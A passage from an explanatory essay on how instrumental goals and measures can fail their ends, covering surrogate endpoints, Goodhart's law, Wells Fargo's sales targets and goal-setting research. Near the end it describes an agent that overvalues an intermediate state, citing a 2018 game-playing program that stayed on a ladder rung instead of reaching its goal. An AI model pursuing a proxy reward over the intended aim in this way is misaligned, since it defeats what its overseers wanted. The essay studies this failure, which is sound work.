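Some goals would serve the end if they covered a longer time or measured something slightly different. Cancer researchers have often measured the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least half. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced bowel cancer, in which adding a second drug to the standard one raised this share from 11% to 23% but hardly changed survival. They suggest that too few tumours disappeared completely, that the shrinkage often didn't last, and that the treatment's toxic effects probably shortened some lives. If the first two explanations are right, the researchers were counting shrinkage that was too small and too brief to improve survival much.

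Taxi drivers can make a similar mistake with money. Suppose a driver can earn 30 an hour on busy days and 15 an hour on slow ones, and goes home each day once he has made 180. Over one day of each kind:

- Busy day: 180 ÷ 30 = 6 hours
- Slow day: 180 ÷ 15 = 12 hours
- Total: 360 in 18 hours

If he worked nine hours on each day instead, he would earn

(9 × 30) + (9 × 15) = 270 + 135 = 405

in the same 18 hours. If he worked 12 hours on the busy day and six on the slow one, he would earn 450. The target makes him stop early when his time is worth most and work late when it is worth least. He reaches it every day, but his rent and his food depend on what he earns over the month.

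He might still have a good reason for the target. A driver who is always tempted to go home early may earn more with a crude daily target than with a monthly goal he keeps putting off. However, a rule of nine hours a day would also keep him at work, without sending him home early on busy days.

Economists disagree about whether drivers behave like this. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, used about 1,800 drivers' trip sheets to estimate how working hours changed with the hourly wage. A strict daily target implies an elasticity of −1, meaning that a 1% higher wage goes with about 1% fewer hours. The estimates were significantly negative in two of the three samples, and averaged about −1 for inexperienced drivers.

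The hourly wage is a driver's income divided by his hours, so mistakes in the recorded hours can create a false pattern. If a driver earns 160 in eight hours but his sheet shows ten, he seems to have worked a longer day at a lower wage. Camerer and his colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' wages on the same day.

Henry Farber reached a different conclusion. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he used about 600 trip sheets to study when drivers ended their shifts, and found that the hours they had worked predicted this much better than the money they had made. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), he used records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more. New drivers who responded less to higher wages were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to take better advantage of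 busy days.

Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In New York trip records from 2013, they found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than money earned earlier in the shift. They explain this with an earnings target that changes during the day. A driver who has an unusually good morning gets used to the money and raises his target, but a sudden good spell late in the shift can still lead him to stop.

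The large data sets make it unlikely that most drivers follow a fixed daily target, and experienced drivers seem to avoid the worst forms of this mistake. The arithmetic shows what such a target would cost a driver who did follow it.

### When regulators accept an intermediate result

Measuring the end itself can take years that patients with a serious disease may not have, so regulators still approve some drugs based on surrogates. In the United States, the FDA can grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious condition if it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company usually has to run a further trial to confirm that benefit.

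In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial Is Underway*, the FDA said it generally intends to require the further trial to be under way before it grants approval. This would normally mean that the trial had begun to enrol patients. The requirement makes a company less likely to sell a drug for years on the basis of a link that nobody is testing.

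In 1996, Fleming and DeMets argued for a stricter division, in which researchers would use surrogates in early trials to choose promising drugs, then measure the real outcome in the final trial except in rare cases. Accelerated approval makes drugs available sooner but with more risk. That can be reasonable for someone who will probably die before the final trial ends, but it would have been a poor choice for the heart patients, who had few or no symptoms and mostly survived without the drugs.

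An intermediate result may also be valuable in itself. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, let patients exercise more but raised the share who died from 23% to 29% in one trial. Being able to climb the stairs matters to people even if it doesn't help them live longer, so a patient might conceivably accept that risk. But as Fleming and DeMets point out, patients and doctors can't make that choice unless someone has measured both effects.

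### What to check before relying on a link

The most useful evidence comes from deliberately changing the instrumental goal and then checking the effect on the end. People with tutors, like people with long streaks, may speak good Spanish mainly because they are keen. Ben would learn more from how beginners like him did after starting lessons, compared with similar beginners who didn't start them.

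He should also work out the most the goal could achieve. On placebo, 16 of the 743 heart patients died from an irregular heartbeat, or about 22 per 1,000. Even a drug that prevented all of those deaths would have done more harm than good if it killed more than 22 patients per 1,000 in some other way. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that these patients had only a moderate risk of such a death. When the possible gain is small, even a fairly small unnoticed side effect can outweigh it.

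Next, he can imagine reaching the goal exactly as he plans to and ask whether the end would still be as likely as usual. This is when he could notice that the flatmate would be doing the lessons. If the goal has a deadline or a number, he can add up the results over the whole period he cares about, as the taxi driver could for a month of shifts.

Finally, he should measure the end itself as early as he can, because an intermediate result can also make a good method look useless. Researchers planned a short trial of interferon gamma for children whose immune cells could not kill bacteria properly, intending to check only whether the drug helped the cells to kill. Before the trial began, they decided to run it for longer and count serious infections as well. Fleming and DeMets report that the drug cut the rate of these infections by 70%, with no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill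 bacteria. If the researchers had kept to their first plan, they would probably have abandoned a treatment that worked.

Ben can do such a test before the summer. After a month with the tutor, he can see how long he and Ana's grandmother talk at Sunday lunch before one of them has to ask Ana for help.

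## When pursuing the instrumental goal harder makes it serve worse

Suppose Ben turns his lunchtime test into a goal and tries to talk with Ana's grandmother for thirty minutes before either of them asks Ana for help. He could do this by learning more Spanish, but also by repeatedly returning to the three subjects he has rehearsed or nodding when he hasn't understood. The link between the minutes and his Spanish wasn't false from the start, but it stopped being reliable once he tried to increase the minutes.

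In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now call this *Goodhart's law*, and usually quote a later version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that version to Strathern (1997).

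Taken literally, the later version is too strong, because a measure can get worse and still be worth following. The damage depends on how the pressure weakens the link. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways that pressure weakens a link

The *regressional* mechanism is the simplest. Ben is choosing a tutor by her rating, where zero is average. Suppose each rating is the tutor's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero with the same variance. One tutor scores 3. Her true value and the error add up to 3, and since they have the same distribution, we should expect each to make up half of the score:

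Expected true value = 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5

If the variances differ, the formula is:

Expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the errors had three times the variance of the true values, the expected true value for a score of 3 would be only 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.75.

When Ben picks a high score, he is partly picking a lucky error. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this happens with any inexact measure. But it does little harm, since with equal variances a tutor who scores 6 still has an expected true value of 3. Ben should choose the tutor with the highest score and expect a true value below that score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because we can correct the estimate with Bayes' rule, as the formula does.

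The *extremal* mechanism appears when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which they learned what it meant. Suppose *h* hours of study a day are worth 10*h* − *h*² to Ben. One hour is worth 9. If he has never tried more than an hour, the *h*² term has been too small to notice, and he might expect eight hours to be worth 72. They are worth only 16, less than the 25 he would get from five hours. *Embedded Agency* says that such failures often come with little or no warning.

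In the *causal* mechanism, the way someone raises a measure changes what the measure depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant describe students who take two tests whose scores are usually correlated. If a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills, scores on one test may become a worse guide to scores on the other. In the simplest case, the teacher changes the marks, which doesn't help anyone learn. Ben does something similar when he rehearses three subjects for lunch.

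The *adversarial* mechanism operates only when other people have goals of their own. In French-colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat-catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, so they would have more tails to sell. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one version of this mechanism with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

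*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional case doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories don't match the original discussion. The scheme is still useful because a correction that works for lucky errors won't work for people selling rat tails.

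### When more pressure still helps

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. They proved that which one applies depends on how often the measure's error is very large (the tail of the error's distribution).

An invented example shows why. A website lists 1,000 tutors:

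- 890 ordinary tutors, who are worth 0 to Ben and have ratings below 1
- 100 good tutors, who are worth 2 and have ratings between 1 and 3
- 10 ordinary tutors who have bought fake reviews, and so are worth 0 but have ratings of 10.

Being choosier about ratings helps Ben at first and then hurts him. If he picks at random, he can expect a tutor worth 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2. If he picks at random from those with a rating of at least 1, he can expect 200 ÷ 110, or about 1.8. If he insists on a rating above 5, only the fakes are left and he gets 0.

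This can happen because a few of the errors are far larger than any difference between the tutors. Normally distributed errors rarely get that large. Only about one in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above the average, so a very high score usually requires a good tutor as well as some luck. Large errors also don't matter much if true values can be just as extreme. If errors and true values have the same distribution, whatever its shape, we should still expect half of a high score to be real, provided the averages exist.

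*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression. As the tail of the error gets heavier relative to the tail of the goal, extra pressure stops helping and then lowers the expected value of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the worst tutors were the most likely to buy reviews, that assumption would fail for Ben, and the top-rated tutors would be worse than average.

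These results mainly concern very strong pressure, so Ben can't use them to decide which rating to stop at. But they do suggest asking of any measure whether it could be wildly wrong or only slightly wrong.

### What the goal leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do damage by leaving something out. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two features, distortion and risk. Distortion is the relevant one here, and a simple model shows how much harm it can do.

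Suppose a conversation in Spanish depends equally on learning words and practising speech. Ben spends *x* hours a week on words and *y* hours on speech, and each hour is worth 4 to him. Effort gets harder the more he does, so the hours cost him ½*x*² and ½*y*²:

Net gain = 4x + 4y − ½x² − ½y²

After *x* hours of words, another hour adds 4 to his net gain but also subtracts about *x* from it, so he should stop at four hours. The same goes for speech, so his total net gain is 16 + 16 − 8 − 8 = 16.

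Now suppose his goal counts only words, so he does no speaking practice. These are his results:

| Hours on words | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

The best he can do is 8, so he loses half of the attainable gain. If he then works harder at his words, he loses the other half too.

For the general case, let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be what an hour of each kind of work is worth to the end, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ the credit that the measure gives for it. Let *b* be the pressure, meaning how much Ben cares about each point on the measure. He chooses his hours to maximise

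b(g₁x + g₂y) − ½x² − ½y²

which gives x = bg₁ and y = bg₂. His true net gain is therefore

b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²)

This is largest when b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) ÷ (g₁² + g₂²), where it equals

(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² ÷ 2(g₁² + g₂²)

If Ben aimed at the end itself, he would choose x = f₁ and y = f₂ and gain ½(f₁² + f₂²). Dividing the first gain by the second gives the largest share he can capture by following the measure:

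**(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² ÷ [(f₁² + f₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)] = cos²θ**

Here θ is the angle between the arrows from the origin to (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂). The end depends equally on words and speech, so its arrow points halfway between the axes. The arrow for a measure that counts only words lies along one axis, so θ is 45° and cos² θ = ½.

Even a crude correction helps a lot. If speech counted half as much as words in the measure, Ben could capture (1 + ½)² ÷ (2 × 1.25) = 90% of the gain. At 90°, following the measure would capture none of the gain, so he would do best to ignore it.

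The model assumes that an hour spent studying words doesn't make speaking practice any harder. If Ben has only one free hour each evening, every hour he spends studying words replaces an hour of speaking practice, and a goal that counts only words could leave him worse off than having no goal.

### Accounts per customer at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, gave its branch staff targets for selling more products to existing customers, a practice called *cross-selling*. It told investors that cross-selling meant selling products that customers wanted, needed and would use, which would serve customers better and increase revenue. It also published the average number of accounts and products per household as proof that the strategy was working.

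According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Wells Fargo accepted as true when it settled with the US government in 2020, people in various parts of the branch business thought by about 2010 that the sales plans were far too high to meet with products customers wanted. Senior managers still raised the plans nearly every year through 2013. According to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors, staff called them "50/50 plans" because the managers expected only half of the regions to meet them.

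Employees found many ways to raise the number. They forged signatures, opened accounts without telling customers, and invented PINs to activate debit cards nobody had asked for. They also persuaded customers and relatives to accept accounts they didn't need. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. Daily targets rose during a yearly campaign called "Jump into January", so bankers often held back December's new accounts to count them in January.

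According to a 2016 order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Wells Fargo's own analysis found 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorised. About 85,000 of them incurred roughly $2 million in fees. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* also reports about 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and fired over 5,300.

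The damage also showed in how many new accounts customers funded. In 2005, they put more than a trivial sum into about 90% of new current and savings accounts. That share had fallen below 80% by 2012, but was above 95% by 2016, after the bank had eased its targets and tightened its checks. Because the bank did both, we can't tell from the recovery how much the targets alone mattered. The January figures are a better test of that. In every year from 2008, customers funded a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than of those opened in an average month. Some of them may just have been short of money after Christmas, but the pattern fits what staff said about the campaign.

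Meanwhile the published number grew by 0.11 in 2013. Of that, 0.04 came from a new product the bank had added to the count, and the rest came from an increase in accounts and products that nobody had used for at least a year. Senior managers later recognised that as many as 10% of the counted accounts had gone unused in the previous 12 months.

The directors' consultants found that the extensive forging of accounts had raised the number very little. They calculated that removing all the unfunded accounts that another firm had identified for the bank, along with the possibly unauthorised ones, would have lowered the number by at most 0.04 in any quarter, from a level of about 6. The bank usually closed unfunded accounts within 90 days, whereas unused debit cards could stay in the count for up to four years.

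This had more than one cause. Branch staff had a goal of their own, which was to keep their jobs, and those the bank fired blamed sales pressure far more often than bonuses. Managers had also raised the target beyond what customers needed. And each year's plan started from the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones, so staff had to open even more worthless accounts to show growth.

In 2004, Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the branch business, wrote to warn a colleague that if you look at one metric alone, "you are asking for low value, unfunded bad cross sell". But the directors found that she resisted changing the sales model once she was in charge. In its *Complaint* (2020) against her, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the bank, with her approval, sometimes delayed removing unused accounts to protect the published figure.

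Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals in September 2016. Its 2020 settlement cost $3 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

### Is goal setting itself to blame?

Psychologists and management researchers had been arguing about such targets for years. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham hold that specific, challenging goals make people perform better than vague ones like "do your best". Their evidence includes hundreds of experiments on dozens of tasks, with thousands of participants on four continents. In 2006 they wrote that performance rises linearly with a goal's difficulty, as long as people are committed to the goal, can reach it and have no conflicting goals.

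Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, accept that such goals are powerful but argue that researchers have largely ignored the harm they do. They compare goal setting to a prescription drug that needs careful dosing and a warning label. Part of their evidence comes from experiments:

- Students proofread a paragraph that contained both grammatical errors and errors of content. Those with a goal of correcting one kind were less likely to correct both than those told to do their best.
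- People choosing stocks had difficult goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work, and sacrificed quality to reach the quantity.
- People with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially when they had only just missed it.

Sears set its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted a car weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000 by 1970, and managers approved the Pinto without performing safety checks. Its fuel tank could catch fire in a collision.

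Ordóñez and colleagues chose the company cases because they went badly, so the cases can't show how often goals do more harm than good. Their example of taxi drivers who stop work at a daily target comes from the early study that later trip records cast doubt on. The experiments are better evidence because they compare people with and without a goal, but they still don't show that the harm usually outweighs the benefit.

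Locke and Latham's evidence has a different gap, because an experiment that scores only the work named in the goal can't show what people neglected in order to do that work. A proofreader given a goal for grammar, for example, could correct more grammar and miss more errors of content. Locke and Latham's condition about conflicting goals also leaves out many ordinary jobs, in which people have to be both fast and careful. They have reported limits themselves, such as a performance goal that interfered with learning in an air traffic control simulation.

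Locke and Latham replied in 2009, and their critics answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), repeating that goals can do both good and systematic harm and calling for research on the full range of effects. The two sides may disagree less about what goals do than about how often the neglected work matters. In Baker's terms, Locke and Latham show that goals produce more of what is measured, and Ordóñez and colleagues show that the angle between the measure and the real aim can be large.

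Instrumental goals are safest when pursuing them leads almost directly to the terminal goal. In Eller College of Management's *How should we be using goals* (2018), Ordóñez describes counting laps to get through a mile swim. Thirty-six laps make a mile, so she can't finish the laps without swimming the mile.

### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to *pair the goal with another* that covers what it leaves out. Ben could count the new subjects that come up at lunch as well as the minutes he lasts. Repeating his three rehearsed subjects would add minutes but no new subjects. However, he would have to keep two tallies while talking to someone he wants to be close to.

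The second goal needs to be hard to reach by the same trick. Wells Fargo began tying district managers' bonuses to the share of new accounts that customers funded, but some employees moved customers' money between accounts to make the new ones look funded. The head of the Arizona branches told a manager to keep that share above the 87.5% minimum but not to aim for 100%, because he might miss sales. The bank also surveyed customers, and one branch deleted at least 192 phone numbers so the bank couldn't call those customers.

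Ben could also *cap his effort*. If his goal is only a word count, four hours a week is best for him, and he gains nothing from eight. The cap doesn't have to be ideal, since two hours or six would still give him a net gain of 6 out of a possible 8. But if the goal is better than he thought, a cap makes him miss further gains, and a low one could stop him just as the work starts to help.

*Stopping at good enough* limits how high a score he looks for, however much effort that takes. On the website with fake reviews, he does better by accepting any tutor rated at least 1 than by choosing the highest-rated one. If the errors were normal, the same rule could leave him with a worse tutor. When the errors and true values have equal variances, a tutor who scores 1 has an expected true value of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for one who scores 3. So he should settle for less when a few scores could be wildly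 wrong, and choose the best when all the errors are small. At work, a "good enough" target can also lead people to stop once they reach it. Ordóñez and colleagues give the example of a saleswoman who meets her monthly quota and spends the rest of the month playing golf.

The most reliable remedy is to check directly whether the end is being achieved, but this is often slow or expensive. The results can also be unwelcome. Wells Fargo's managers developed a count of the products that customers had used, then decided not to publish it, partly because they feared questions about past sales. If people know exactly what the check will measure, they can also aim at that instead of the end. An employer can make the checks unannounced, but then employees bear the risk of not knowing which work will count.

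Ben wants to be close to Ana's family, so he could ask Ana every month or two whether her grandmother enjoys talking to him. Ana might be too kind to answer honestly, and if he asked every week, he would probably start performing for her grandmother as well.

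## When a means comes to be wanted for its own sake

When Ben nods at something he hasn't understood so he can count another minute, he still knows what the minutes are for. But people can also stop caring what a means is for. Suppose by June Ben has kept his app streak going for 150 days. At Sunday lunch, Ana's grandmother starts telling him in slow Spanish how she met her husband. Ben remembers that he hasn't done today's lesson and does it on his phone under the table while she talks. He started the streak so that he could have conversations like this one, and now he is missing one to keep the streak going.

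### How the change happens in a person

John Stuart Mill described this change in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought that money is originally valuable only for what it will buy, and is otherwise no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. Yet many people come to want money for itself. Their wish to have it can be stronger than their wish to spend it, and can keep growing while they lose interest in what it could buy. Mill explained this by association. Someone who has found for years that money brings satisfaction starts to find satisfaction in having it.

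Mill needed this account to defend his view that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Some people want virtue for its own sake, which seems to contradict that view. Mill agreed that they do, but said that virtue had become part of their happiness, as money had become part of the miser's. G. E. Moore, who proposed the isolation test, ridiculed this answer by asking whether Mill meant that the miser's coins were part of the miser's pleasure. Moore is right that a coin can't be part of a feeling, but Mill's account of how people come to want money for its own sake could be true even if his view of happiness is wrong.

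Mill also separated wanting something from doing it out of habit. A person may carry on with an old plan without deciding on it again, and while no longer enjoying it. If Ben does his lesson every evening only because his phone reminds him, and wouldn't care if he lost the streak, he has a habit. If losing it would upset him even though his Spanish was fine, he probably wants the streak for itself.

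In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport named this change *functional autonomy*. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then continue without them, as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed. A man who first went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after he retires. A craftsman may keep doing careful work when neither his pay nor anyone's praise depends on it. Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult motive back to a few basic drives. He thought that even a correct account of a motive's origin would not explain what keeps it going now.

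Allport's examples don't prove that the new motive serves no further end. The retired sailor may miss the company, or miss being good at something. The substitution test could help here. If he had good company and skilled work on land and still longed for the sea, Allport's description would fit him better. We also can't use the idea to predict which means will turn into ends. Most people who learn to drive to get to work never come to love driving.

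### Working for points

A means can start to distort people's choices within minutes. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) studied what they call a *medium*, a token such as points or money that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. It has no value of its own, but people can trade it for something they want.

In one experiment, students chose between a six-minute task and a seven-minute task. One group worked directly for ice cream, and the other worked for points that they could exchange for the same ice cream:

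| | Six-minute task | Seven-minute task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points | A gallon of vanilla | A gallon of pistachio | About three quarters chose six minutes |
| Points | 60 points | 100 points | More than half chose seven minutes |

The students in the second group knew they could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 points for pistachio. They therefore had the same choice as the first group, but many more of them did the longer task and took the less popular flavour.

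The points made the longer task look well worth the extra time. It took 17% longer and earned 67% more points, but the only use for the extra 40 points was to get pistachio instead of vanilla. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they describe two others. A medium can make an uncertain reward look certain, as when an airline credits a passenger with points after every flight, though he can't be sure of finding a free seat when he wants to use them. A medium can also make returns look steady when they are shrinking. If every hour of work earns a meal voucher, the fifth hour seems as rewarding as the first, even though few people would want a fifth meal that evening.

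Three other studies in the paper found similar effects. Spiller and Ariely (2020) still cite the finding, alongside research showing that people respond to the stated size of a wage even when its buying power stays the same. For example, a 3% pay rise can feel like a gain in a year when prices also rise by 3%.

The experiment doesn't show that the students wanted points as a miser wants money, since they traded them in for ice cream. Some of them may also have taken the higher number of points required for the pistachio as a hint that it was better. Most likely, they made the milder mistake of comparing the points instead of the ice creams. But a person could make that mistake every day for years and live much as if he wanted the points themselves.

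### Managers who take the measure for the strategy

Firms often turn a broad aim into numbers so that managers can follow it. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) calls it *surrogation* when managers act as though the number were the aim. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019), co-written by Tayler, gives the example of a company that wants to delight its customers and tracks this with survey scores. Its staff start urging customers to give them a 10, because anything less counts as a failure. This may raise the scores, but it puts customers off.

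In two experiments, Choi and his co-authors found that managers whose pay depended on one measure of a strategic aim were more prone to surrogation than those whose pay depended on several. The article suggests that having several measures makes it more obvious that none of them captures the whole strategy. For *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 people online to read a business case and make decisions as managers. Those whose pay depended on performance surrogated more than those on fixed pay. Whether the case described a strict or a flexible company culture made no significant difference.

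However, people whose pay depends on a number have a good reason to pursue it, even if they aren't confused about anything. The 2019 article treats the false accounts at Wells Fargo as a case of surrogation. But an employee who forged a signature to keep her job still wanted the account only as a means, though to her own end rather than the bank's.

To find real confusion between a measure and the aim it represents, researchers have to remove the pay tied to the measure. An experiment reported in *Surrogation* did this and found that the presence of a measure alone was enough to make managers surrogate. The results also supported the idea that keeping the real aim in mind takes more mental effort than following the number. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* recorded people's brain activity and found that more activity and longer response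 times went with less surrogation. This correlation doesn't prove that managers could avoid the mistake by making themselves think for longer.

### Rules and lost purposes in organisations

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton described how rules can become ends in themselves. A large office needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly. In time they treat the rules as absolute and stop thinking about what the rules are for. They then apply the rules to cases that nobody foresaw when writing them. Merton called this the *displacement of goals*.

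His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become a US citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that his trip to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, even though he had travelled on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. If the rule was meant to ensure that new citizens had real ties to the country, the expedition was a poor reason to refuse him.

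The officials may not have cared about the rule for its own sake. They may have followed it only to help their careers, since officials can get into trouble for making an exception but rarely for following the rule. Merton thought that career incentives and a real attachment to the rules both played a part.

In *Lost Purposes*, Yudkowsky explains how an organisation can lose sight of its end even if nobody in it confuses means with ends. He imagines splitting the trip to buy chocolate among several people. One of them gets paid every time he opens a car door, because door openings are easy to count. He doesn't care whether the driver reaches the supermarket or anyone eats chocolate. So he keeps opening doors, which is sensible for him, although a single shopper who did this would seem insane.

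Yudkowsky argues that organisations can reward today only what they can measure today, which usually means intermediate steps towards their goal. He describes committees that choose school textbooks partly by how many subjects each book covers. Publishers therefore include as many as they can, and teachers get through less than a quarter of the book before the year ends. The children who use the books don't sit on the committee. Yudkowsky gives no evidence for this account, so it only illustrates how the problem could arise. But it suggests that reminding people of the organisation's purpose may not help much if their pay or jobs depend on something else.

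### Do people lose track of their own plans?

Yudkowsky thinks individuals mostly avoid this problem, and writes that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. For example, once the shopper hears that the chocolate is gone, she doesn't keep opening her car door.

Some evidence supports him. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who took part in choosing a strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not detectably reduce surrogation. So it seems to help if the plan is in some sense a person's own, though the experiment shows only that choosing makes surrogation less common.

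The 2019 article describes how Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group, put this idea into practice. Most lower back pain goes away within a few weeks, so the group wanted fewer unnecessary scans and operations. It tracked whether doctors waited at least four weeks before recommending them. Doctors could easily have started to treat the wait as the goal. But they had helped design the strategy, and the target was only 80% because some patients need treatment immediately. An executive at the group said the doctors had repeatedly made the right decision despite the measure. The article doesn't compare them with doctors who had no part in the design, so we can't tell how much their involvement mattered.

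The ice-cream experiment is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view. Each student was acting for herself, and the whole plan took about seven minutes, yet the points still changed what many of them chose. Yudkowsky could reply that the experimenters had invented the points. Ben's streak is similarly mixed because he chose the app, but its maker decided to count the days.

Mill's miser is a better counterexample, because nobody else planned his savings for him. His plan takes much longer than the shopper's. She needs to remember the chocolate for perhaps half an hour, and she learns from the news about the earthquake that the trip is now pointless. The miser saves for decades and never gets such news. Yudkowsky is therefore probably right about short plans whose end is easy to keep in mind. He is less likely to be right about plans that take years, especially when the person can count the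 means every day but hardly ever sees the end.

His own observation is also weak evidence about long plans, because a man who saves hard for retirement behaves much the same whether or not he still intends to spend the money.

### How a small credit for the means can ruin the end

An agent can do very badly even if it overrates a means only slightly. Marklund and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and her vegetables, showed this with a simple model. An agent moves step by step between three states:

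- *The common state* is worth 0 per step. Each time the agent tries to leave, it has a small chance, ε, of reaching the instrumental goal.
- *The instrumental goal* is worth −1 per step. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the terminal goal.
- *The terminal goal* is worth a large reward, M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.02. The agent needs 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step at each of the two goals. A full lap therefore takes 52 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, so the average is

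19 ÷ 52 = 0.37 per step.

The agent can't do better than this. The worst it can do is stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the agent mistakenly credits the instrumental goal with 1 instead of −1. By its own scoring, its options look like this:

- Keep doing laps: (1 + 20) ÷ 52 = 0.40 per step
- Stay at the instrumental goal: 1 per step

The agent stays, and its true average falls from 0.37 to −1. It still gives the terminal goal its full 20 points, and the credit for the instrumental goal is only a twentieth of that. But it can collect the credit at every step and the 20 points only about once in 52 steps. With these numbers, any credit above about 0.39 would make it stay.

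The paper calls this kind of mistake *conflation*, in which the agent confuses a state's reward with its value. The *reward* is how good it is to be in that state now. The *value* also counts the rewards the agent can expect afterwards, compared with its usual average. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the 20 points are only one step away. If the common state's value is set at 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.3 and the terminal goal about 19.6.

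An agent conflates the two if it scores each state by

**score = (1 − β) × reward + β × value**

where β, the degree of conflation, is more than 0 and at most 1. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes nothing. If β is 0.1, the scores are:

- Instrumental goal: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.3 = 0.93
- Terminal goal: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 19.6 = 19.96

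These are almost the same as the scores of 1 and 20 above, so conflating the two by only about 10% is enough to give the agent the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues proved that in this three-state model, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises its mistaken scores will average −1 if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. For a given reward and chance of leaving, though, some conflation may be harmless. With a reward of 20 and a chance of 0.02, the agent goes wrong only if β is above about 0.07.

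They expect the mistake to be severe under two conditions. The first is that the agent can't often visit the states with high rewards. If its chance of leaving the common state were 0.5, a lap would take only four steps and score 21 ÷ 4 = 5.25 per step, so the agent would ignore the 1 point for staying. The second is that the agent can often visit a state with a high value but a reward well below average. If being at the instrumental goal were really worth 0.3, staying there would lose the agent only about 0.09 per step.

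The miser seems to meet both conditions. Buying the house he was saving for would empty his account, which would take years to refill, whereas he can enjoy looking at his balance every day. If he never spends the money, he goes without things he would otherwise want.

The paper is mainly about machines like Alice's assistant, because a common method of learning from people's choices can wrongly treat the value of a step as its reward. The paper describes a 2018 study in which a program learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

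The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to later work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, where the scores are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The model also leaves out boredom. Ben might give up the streak after 300 days just because he is sick of it.

### Credit that can be taken back

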